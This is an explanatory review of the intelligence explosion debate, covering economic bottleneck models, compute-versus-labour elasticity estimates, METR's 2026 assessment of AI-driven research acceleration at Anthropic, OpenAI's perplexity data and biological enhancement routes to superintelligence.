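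In traditional industries the direct effect alone is well below 1%. If it were 0.5%, AI systems would have to contribute more than another 0.5% for the total to exceed 1%. Evidence from human research is mainly about the direct effect, so it can't settle the question by itself.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, made a related argument in 2017. He argued that scientific progress has been roughly steady even though science builds on its own discoveries and employs more people every decade. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) answered his arguments one by one without trying to prove that an explosion will happen. It added that people should reject bad arguments that an explosion is impossible, even if that conclusion is true.

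### What Chalmers and Bostrom would have to show

Thorstad thinks the two leading philosophical defences of the hypothesis fail to meet the burden of proof. Chalmers's main support for the proportionality thesis is his comparison between Turing and an average person. Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when most of the easy discoveries were still available. Sceptics can agree that returns were high in the 1940s and still expect them to fall.

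He also doubts that the example is about intelligence. Some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Chalmers can avoid this problem by talking only about design skill, but the objection about timing remains, because Chalmers's argument needs dozens of successive gains and a single early success is little evidence for the later ones.

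The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more detailed account in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In his model,

rate of growth in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort spent improving the system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If a machine does its own research, optimisation power rises with its intelligence, I, so growth is exponential when recalcitrance is constant. Bostrom assumes instead that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, which makes the growth rate I² and the growth hyperbolic. In his example, intelligence increases a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

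Bostrom offers several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Engineers could tidy up the first brain emulation, give a system more to read or run it on more hardware. Thorstad finds these improvements plausible but sees no reason to expect them to continue long enough to produce a superintelligence. Bostrom also suggests that a single clever insight might be enough, or that a system might cross a threshold in general reasoning and begin to improve itself rapidly. Thorstad replies that Bostrom is only restating the hope that an intelligence explosion will occur.

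The argument for 1/I rests on history. Bostrom supposes that computing capacity doubled every 18 months while the effort behind it stayed roughly constant. Each doubling would then have added twice as much capacity as the last for the same effort, so the effort per unit of capacity halved. Thorstad replies that effort in the chip industry rose 18-fold, and concludes that recalcitrance has been increasing.

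That conclusion doesn't follow from the chip figures, because Bostrom's recalcitrance is the effort per unit of improvement, not per doubling. Over 21 doublings, the number of transistors added each year grew about two-million-fold while effort grew 18-fold, so the effort per transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. This is slightly slower than a 1/I decline, but in Bostrom's model it still gives hyperbolic growth.

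Thorstad's better objection is that transistor counts don't measure intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who surveyed chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, and found that exponentially more computing power had brought only linear gains in each. If intelligence behaves in the same way, each unit of it takes more computing power than the last, and Bostrom's model no longer produces an intelligence explosion.

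But a linear gain on one scale can be exponential on another. For example, when a chess player's rating rises linearly, the odds of beating a given opponent rise exponentially. Thorstad invited defenders of the hypothesis to produce a plausible measure of performance that has grown exponentially. METR's time horizons, first published a year later, are a candidate. They measure the length of software task that a system can finish, which is only a rough guide to how well it could design its successor.

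### When one step stays slow

Slow experiments are one example of a bottleneck. If machines make 90% of the work on any project instant and the rest takes as long as before, the whole goes only ten times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes

1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p/s]

times as fast. With p = 0.9 and s = 10, the speedup is 5.3. Going from ten times as fast to infinitely fast on 90% of the work doesn't even double the speed of the whole.

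Thorstad thinks fast, sustained self-improvement would have to overcome every important bottleneck, which he considers unlikely. Some steps involve mining, building factories and generating electricity, and nobody expects those to become thousands of times faster overnight.

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes the difficulty of finding enough useful work for AI agents as a bottleneck inside the laboratory. A researcher who directs three or four agents gets much more done, and a few people can make good use of 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of useful tasks for 300 or 400 every day. He expects agents to have the same trouble directing one another, because similar models tend to produce similar ideas. He also thinks competition for money and computing power inside a company will keep people involved in the important decisions.

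Amdahl's law assumes that the slow share of the work stays the same. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes progress in efficiency from progress in capability. More efficient systems do more research on the same chips, but they still wait for people to finish the tasks only people can do. More capable systems take over some of those tasks, reducing the slow share. If the human share of the work falls from 10% to 5% and then to 1%, the maximum speedup rises from 10-fold to 20-fold and then to 100-fold.

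Whether the bottleneck lasts therefore depends on how fast the human share shrinks compared with how fast research gets harder. The model omits shortages of computing power for experiments, which would remain even if the human share fell to zero.

### Computing power for experiments

An AI researcher usually has to train a model to find out whether an idea works. Machines could produce a million new ideas a day, but a company with a fixed stock of chips can test only some of them. How much this limit matters depends on whether more thought can make up for fewer experiments.

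The elasticity of substitution, which Nordhaus examined for the whole economy, also measures how easily computing power can replace researchers. The two are substitutes if it is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Complements are of limited use without each other.

The table shows how research output changes when computing power stays fixed and the number of researchers grows. The two inputs have equal weight, and all values start at 1.

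| Researchers | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 1 | Output, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 1,000 | about 250,000 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, a million researchers produce barely more than a hundred. The ceiling on output would be higher if computing power had a smaller initial weight. With a weight of one tenth, output could rise tenfold.

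Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the actual elasticity. They show that if it is above 1, the outcome depends, as usual, on whether adding researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If it is below 1, an explosion on fixed hardware requires discoveries to make further discoveries so much easier that a constant number of human researchers could also have produced an explosion. They find that fairly implausible.

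They gathered 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Over that period computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used much more of it per employee. Taken at face value, the data give an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would mean that cognitive work could easily replace computing power.

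Whitfill and Wu's other estimate assumes that researchers need experiments on nearly the same scale as the company's largest models. As those models grew, each experiment became more expensive, even though computing power was getting cheaper. When they count experiments instead of computing power, they estimate an elasticity of −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

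The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing power each company used for research. A press report put OpenAI's research spending in 2024 at a third of its spending on training, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, so the −0.10 comes from data in which one of the two inputs hardly varies. If the higher estimate were right, allowing for the size of the largest models should have made little difference, but it changed the result completely.

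Finding out how well small experiments predict large ones would settle the matter more directly. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is reliable, a company can run a thousand tests with the resources needed for one full-scale test. A fixed advantage like this only postpones the bottleneck, but if machines keep getting better at learning from small tests, the bottleneck eases as they improve. More efficient software alone would not help, because it would enlarge the company's largest models and its experiments in the same proportion.

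Companies can also buy more chips with the money their AI systems earn. Cunningham and colleagues note that this loop could relieve shortages of computing power and data. But construction and financing limit its speed, so it could more easily produce fast growth over years than an explosion within weeks.

### The slowdown hypothesis and the complexity brake

Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti argued in the 2013 volume that progress toward human-like AI was slowing down. They based this on the recent history of neuroscience and AI, where progress seemed to them to get harder as researchers learned how much remained to explain. They found none of the philosophical objections to intelligent machines compelling. Their historical argument has aged badly, because they were writing just before neural networks began the run of successes that led to today's systems.

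The book pairs their chapter with a commentary by Yudkowsky. His 2007 essay had already separated two issues that slowdown arguments tend to combine. Slow progress by human researchers would delay the first machine able to improve itself, but would not show how quickly that machine could then improve.

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a similar case in a 2011 article called "The Singularity Isn't Near". They argued that as scientists learn more about a natural system such as the brain, they need more specialised knowledge to make further progress, an effect the article called the "complexity brake". They also argued that faster computers would not be enough for a singularity, because the software would require a deep understanding of human thought, and such understanding does not grow exponentially.

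Kurzweil replied within days that the brain can't be as complicated as Allen believed, because its design has to fit into the genome. He estimated that the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, about half of which describe the brain. He concluded that the brain's trillions of connections must come from a modest number of patterns, repeated many times and then shaped by learning.

The size of the instructions is a poor measure of how hard the result is to understand, since a very short program can behave in ways that nobody can predict. But Kurzweil was right that machines could acquire much of their ability by learning. Allen's brake applies to understanding intelligence, and for a time at least, engineers were able to build language models without first explaining human thought.

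Lambert thinks the brake now also applies to building AI models. In his Interconnects essay, he writes that over 90% of the difficulty in refining a trained model lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, and that the best researchers are those who can make many separate improvements work together. Machines are good at raising a single score, which is a different skill. He expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential.

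He also quotes a summary of Allen's argument, according to which the number of patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900 and has fallen since. This is weak evidence that something is holding back technological progress, because patent laws and business habits have changed a great deal. The population has also grown several times over, so the total number of patents could have risen even as the number per person fell.

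### Naam's estimate and the replies

In September the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) calculated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop through which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, but no sudden leap to superintelligence. He added that he might be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that better data are badly needed.

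His most striking evidence comes from OpenAI, whose researchers increased their use of AI 124-fold, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The number of experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. Naam takes this as a sign of steeply diminishing returns. The figures show that more AI activity is not the same as more research, but the gap could also reflect a shortage of chips. In that case, researchers might have used the extra AI activity to choose better experiments, and counting experiments would not measure that benefit.

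Naam's chart of the loop links to the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, who estimate that the loop is much closer to the threshold. They measure the ability of AI systems with an index that combines many benchmarks. They calculate that for acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since the arrival of coding agents, the gain per point has been about 9%, which is 60% of the required gain, compared with 10% to 20% on Naam's estimate. They call the calculation rough but add that the gain per point has been rising, so the loop could soon become strong enough.

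In a follow-up essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) asked whether using many agents could make up for a weak self-improvement loop. He concluded from the available experiments that extra agents mostly help a team solve problems faster and do much less to help it solve harder ones. He then extended the curves from these experiments to a billion agents, a very long extrapolation, and found that they fall far below what models of an intelligence explosion assume. The economist Noah Smith, who published both essays on his blog, noted in his introduction that many people credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

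Smith (2026) reviewed the debate in November in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* He placed the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas on the sceptical side. They found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of progress was costing more. He placed METR on the other side because it guessed that AI itself had caused most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic. Smith is agnostic, and doubts that the answer matters as much as people think. He expects ordinary progress to produce systems that look godlike by 2040 anyway.

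The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, gave the fullest reply to the sceptics' general case. He compares AI research to mathematics, where AI went from poor to superhuman within a few years because computers can check the answers. AI research offers similar checks, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen. Once machines do this research well, he expects them to make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6.

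One of Patel's readers, Cindy Wu, objected that choosing a good measure is most of the work, because a system can raise its score without getting better at what the score is meant to measure. Patel answered that real advances tend to carry over to other tasks. Engineers designed the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, for translation, and it also turned out to be good at writing and producing images.

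Patel has a good answer to the claim that research is too vague for machines to learn, but a weaker one to Naam's point about costs. A computer can check a proof very quickly, whereas testing an idea about training can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. So the comparison with mathematics works best for ideas whose value is clear from small experiments.

### How far off the ceiling is

Thorstad's remaining doubt is about physics. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them more densely makes chips overheat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Growth that depends on shrinking transistors has to stop, and he expects growth by any other route to run into physical limits eventually.

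The physical limits are still some distance away. In 2023 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that chips of the present kind could become about 200 times as energy-efficient as those then in use. Other designs might go much further, since the theoretical limits on computation are many orders of magnitude beyond any existing machine. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains. Even if its chips were only as energy-efficient as the brain, it could do far more thinking than any one person.

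Thorstad is right that physics rules out endless growth, but an intelligence explosion doesn't require it. Hyperbolic growth with a ceiling a thousand times above its starting point still rises steeply before it levels off, and would allow nearly everything people hope or fear from a singularity. In the near term, the time it takes to build chip factories and power stations limits growth more than the laws of physics do.

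## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

Anthropic is probably improving its Claude models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, according to the central estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which the evaluation group METR published on 5 November 2026. Arguments about self-improving machines had long lacked outside measurements from a leading AI company. But readers can't check much of this assessment, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

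### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and studied internal records of test scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. It did not try the unreleased models itself.

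METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online explanation of the index, puts Anthropic's version at about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners often need to compare pupils who sat different papers. In a common form of it, the chance that a model solves a task is

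1 / (1 + e^(−s(a − d))),

where a is the model's ability, d is the task's difficulty, and s is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once.

METR looked for acceleration by fitting one straight line to the scores before October 2025 and another to the later scores, then comparing the slopes.

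| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers only the error in each model's score and ignores the choice of models. The wider range comes mainly from different assumptions about how difficulty is spread across the tasks, and METR said most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Chalmers's argument has the same problem, since the size of a gain in ability depends on the scale used to measure it.

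METR offered two explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

The result depends heavily on the unreleased models. The scores of public models alone could be read as a single jump when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models rule out this reading. Adding them raised the estimate from the 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document to 1.9. But a jump may still be part of the explanation. When dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform*, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fitted the points well.

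METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

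### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR could disclose the removals and describe them in general terms. The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

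Outsiders can argue about the index scores and the lines METR drew through them, but not about the basis for the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. METR's judgement that progress had roughly doubled also relied partly on unpublished evidence, and the team was not unanimous about it.

METR disclosed other limits. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capability work. One member of the METR team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies by criticising redactions.

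### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* as having two conditions. Overall capabilities must be improving, or be about to improve, twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI doing the research caused the speedup, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

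In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but still less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, though a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

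METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

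The measurements are too imprecise to settle this, since the main estimate's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. The baseline is also uncertain. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. METR thought those 19 months might have been unusually slow for Anthropic. If they were, progress could have doubled by METR's measure without meeting the policy's first condition.

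### How well a model predicts text

OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, the loss for that token is −ln p, and researchers average this over the whole text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39. Its perplexity, e raised to the power of the loss, would be 4, equivalent to choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

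In "Perplexity and Intelligence", published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the losses of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own computer code. For METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two lines to these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

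Scaling laws, which relate loss to the computing power and data used in training, suggest the opposite. Under a typical scaling law, each tenfold increase in computing power removes the same fraction of the remaining avoidable loss. If that fraction is 11% and the avoidable loss starts at 1, three tenfold increases reduce it by 0.11, then 0.10, then 0.09. Steady growth in computing power should therefore bring smaller and smaller improvements.

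A forum user offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026). gw suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and that a model it released in about March 2026 combined two years of accumulated research. On this account, people did most of the work, and OpenAI was catching up. gw doesn't claim this is definitely true, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

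OpenAI's figures give this some support. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 scored about the same. OpenAI had therefore reached GPT-5.5's level in early 2025 with GPT-4.5, a larger model. If the recent drop is entirely catch-up, the average over the whole period is a fairer baseline. On METR's two lines that average is about 0.05 a year, which makes the recent pace three times the baseline instead of seven.

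The measurement may also be part of the explanation. Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's graph was an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small. Some also worry that the figures don't account for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens, although that change came with GPT-4o in 2024, well before the recent drop.

Loss also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. In the second stage, called reinforcement learning, companies reward a model for solving problems, writing working code and giving helpful answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. The two had roughly the same loss, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, raised the same limitation in *Measuring model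 capabilities for pacing the frontier* when he published the company's loss curve in December.

In the reverse case, OpenAI's loss broke its earlier trend while Epoch's index and another capability index did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR researchers that the mismatch might arise because models differ in how well they use longer outputs. Until someone explains the mismatch, a sevenfold change in how fast loss falls should not be read as a sevenfold change in how fast models become more capable.

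### A late arrival at Anthropic

Another possible explanation for the change at Anthropic is that the company got the same benefit from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had got a year earlier. OpenAI's progress on Epoch's index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models. In a recent comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) points out that Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their progress also roughly doubled in speed. Few people credited AI research assistants with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough.

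This explanation also fits METR's lower figure for all developers, because a change that reaches companies one at a time looks smaller in the combined data. Epoch AI's earlier *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fits it too. It found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was a set of programming tasks that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on. Nostalgebraist's account doesn't refute METR, which also thought that factors other than AI had mattered in late 2025. They disagree mainly about why the faster pace has lasted, and most of METR's evidence on that is secret.

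Computing power for experiments is another possible cause. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would give them more chips. He uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experimental computing power^0.45.

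If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up. Applying that share to METR's 80% gives 44% for AI and the remaining 36% for additional chips.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many more chips its researchers received. If chips were scarce and expensive, the company would have added fewer, and AI's share would be larger. The calculation also depends on what counts as a cause, since on Tadepalli's account the company moved the chips because of AI. But the distinction matters for an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, which has to work without a growing supply of chips.

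### One speed-up or a continuing loop

METR's main estimate is of a single change from one steady rate of progress to a faster one, whereas an intelligence explosion requires each gain in capability to increase the pace again. Two straight lines cannot show whether this is happening, because that would require a trend that curves upwards after October 2025.

METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". For now, AI mostly helps people do the research.

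*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop into three links. More capable AI provides more research labour, the extra labour increases total research effort, and the extra effort makes AI more capable. Each link can be strong or weak independently of the others.

Davidson now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, because two years' worth of gains on the index seem to have produced far more extra labour than he expected. But much of the direct evidence is poor. Anthropic staff who voted with emoji in informal Slack polls estimated, on average, that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In May, it had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and for counting a missing answer as a negative one (METR, 2026).

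Experiments are more reliable than polls, and METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small one. METR gave participants eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes AI models, and randomly assigned each of them one of two Claude models. Participants with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The newer model therefore made them about 1.8 times as fast on this one well-defined task.

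The second link depends on whether extra labour is useful without extra chips. METR's figures offer a way to test the views of economists who expect a severe bottleneck. If labour and chips have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, extra labour alone can at most double research output. If Anthropic's overall progress doubled while training computation grew at its usual rate, its software progress must have more than doubled. But this counts against a severe bottleneck only if the supply of chips for experiments did not also speed up, an assumption Tadepalli doubts.

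Davidson later became more cautious about this link. In his first version, on 12 November, he wrote that the evidence "rules out" strong bottleneck views. Six days later he wrote that it counts against the most extreme ones, and that a shortage of chips could still limit the speed-up to several times today's pace. METR expected no significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

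The evidence on the third link is indirect. If factors other than AI caused part of the speed-up, the same research effort must have produced more progress than before, perhaps because reinforcement learning opened up easy improvements. Davidson points out that people who doubt AI's contribution should therefore raise their estimate of this link, unless they think hiring or experimental computing power also sped up. He considers the link a little stronger than before, though the easy improvements may not last.

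He concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely but that the evidence "could still go either way". Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that the gain from the loop is 60% of what it needs to sustain itself, which is consistent with his conclusion. Naam's estimate was even lower.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra finds the same report much more alarming. She argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by far more, and she estimates in three steps that they are working about ten times as fast.

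Cotra first separates software from chips. If each normally contributes half of the progress and chips keep improving at the usual rate, software has to improve three times as fast as usual for overall progress to double in speed. If software normally contributes two thirds, it has to improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty.

Software research in turn needs both labour and experiments. She assumes that they are equally important, so progress is proportional to the square root of labour when the supply of chips is fixed. Labour then has to increase by the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the company needs a growing amount of labour just to maintain the new pace. She estimates that labour has to increase about ten times in total, with a lot of uncertainty.

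If AI keeps improving and speeds up AI researchers further, the process can compound. Cotra's "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year. That conclusion holds only if the doubling is real and mostly due to AI, and if labour keeps rising fast enough to outweigh both the growing difficulty of research and any shortage of chips.

The second step is the easiest to dispute. If Anthropic increased its researchers' computing power in proportion to their productivity, as Tadepalli suggests, two to three times the labour would be enough to make software progress two to three times as fast. Cotra's figure of ten would then be much too high, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. She notes that the staff polls gave a similar figure, but staff were reporting how productive they felt, so the agreement isn't strong confirmation.

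### The sceptics in December 2025

At the end of 2025, sceptics could still reasonably say that nobody had observed AI accelerating its own development. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) describes METR's trial with experienced programmers in the first half of 2025, in which AI tools made them 20% slower. METR began a second trial that August, but many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The trial therefore lacked the people most likely to benefit from AI, and METR judged the results unreliable.

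An acceleration that began in October 2025 would also have been nearly invisible by December. On dprkay's reading of METR's chart, Anthropic's index has been rising by 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before the break. After two months, the two lines would differ by little more than two points, while two versions of what is probably the same model can differ by 1.6 or 1.7.

Later data are hard to reconcile with no acceleration. Anthropic's index and OpenAI's loss both improved faster in 2026, even though they measure different things. METR's main interval excludes an unchanged pace, although its lowest alternative estimate, 1.1, is close to that. Sceptics have a stronger case about the cause, because the public data fit a one-time gain from reinforcement learning and a recovery in pretraining about as well as they fit the early stages of a loop. More data on the index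 could help separate these explanations, since a one-time gain should leave a straight line and a strengthening loop should bend it upwards.

### What AI researchers think

AI researchers disagreed about the intelligence explosion argument long before AI's effect on research could be measured. In a survey published in 2017, Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers with papers at two leading machine learning conferences about one version of it. This version held that once machines do nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. Of those who answered, 29% thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21% thought the chances about even, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

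Severin Field and colleagues published a smaller but more detailed study in 2026, based on interviews with 25 researchers at leading AI companies and universities. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI systems to develop gradually from assistants into autonomous developers, but they disagreed about what would happen after that. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers, who see internal results but also have more reason to believe in their own products. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, just before the break in METR's data.

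## Enhanced brains and uploaded minds

Superintelligence could come from people who improve their own brains or copy their minds into computers, rather than from a machine built from scratch. Part III of *Singularity Hypotheses* covers these two routes. Both could in principle produce a feedback loop like the one AI companies now hope for or fear, but at very different speeds.

### Pearce's biointelligence explosion

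In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce (2012) expects superintelligence to come from our own descendants. He describes two loops. In the first, parents select or edit the genes of their children, who grow up more intelligent and design better genes for the next generation. Pearce thinks this would take "hundreds and perhaps thousands of years", too slow to count as a singularity. His explosion depends on the second loop, in which living adults edit their own genes and use their improved minds to find further edits. AI programs built for narrow tasks would help by simulating each edit before the adults make it.

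The pace depends on the generation time. Suppose that every cycle raises ability by 10%, so that 49 cycles multiply it more than a hundredfold. The cycle lengths here are only illustrative:

| Loop | One cycle | 49 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Parents edit their children's genes | 20 years | 980 years |
| Adults edit their own genes after a ten-year trial | 10 years | 490 years |
| Adults edit their own genes and judge the result after a year | 1 year | 49 years |
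| Software designs better software | 3 months | 12 years |

Even the first row is optimistic, because few people do original genetics research at 20. The third row holds only if people skip proper safety trials, which Pearce says would take decades. He expects enthusiasts to go ahead without them.

Pearce's own example shows the risk. In 1999 Joe Tsien and colleagues gave mice extra copies of a gene for a receptor involved in learning. The mice learned better but also seem to have become more sensitive to pain. Pearce suggests that a person who copied the experiment could add a variant of another gene that dulls pain. Each correction may have side effects too, and the number of possible combinations grows very quickly.

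The roboticist Illah Nourbakhsh, whose commentary Eden and colleagues print after the chapter, had seen this happen with robots. In the 1980s engineers tried to build intelligent robots in layers, perfecting simple behaviours before adding more complex ones. The second layer caused errors in the first, and by the fourth the side effects overwhelmed the project. Nourbakhsh expected gene editors to spend most of their time undoing unintended consequences. Simulation would help only if it were as accurate as reality, and he saw no sign of a computer capable of that accuracy. A computer that could predict how an edited genome changes a mind would also be a huge advance in AI, so the faster software loop might well start first.

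Robin Hanson doubts that human enhancement can go far once people have taken the easy gains. Evolution has been adjusting the brain for a very long time, and a simple change with no drawbacks would probably have spread already. Pearce's partial answer is that evolution worked under limits that no longer apply. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, for example, and he imagines people reshaping the skull to hold a larger brain. That might allow large gains, but a bigger brain probably has to develop during childhood, which brings back the 20-year cycle.

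### Why Pearce rules out digital minds

Pearce also backs biology because of what philosophers call the binding problem. When someone watches a red ball roll past, different groups of brain cells respond to its colour, shape and movement, yet the person experiences one ball. Nobody knows how the brain does this. Pearce points out that the 1.3 billion people of China would not become a single conscious mind however well they communicated, and asks why billions of separate neurons should be any different.

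Pearce answers that quantum states spread across the brain unite the separate signals. Ordinary digital computers don't work this way, so he predicts that they will never be conscious in any important sense, and that an uploaded mind would not be a mind. He accepts that his view is not mainstream. The physicist Max Tegmark has estimated that heat would destroy such states within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, which most people consider far too short to matter for thought. Pearce replies that the brain may run through an extremely rapid series of these states.

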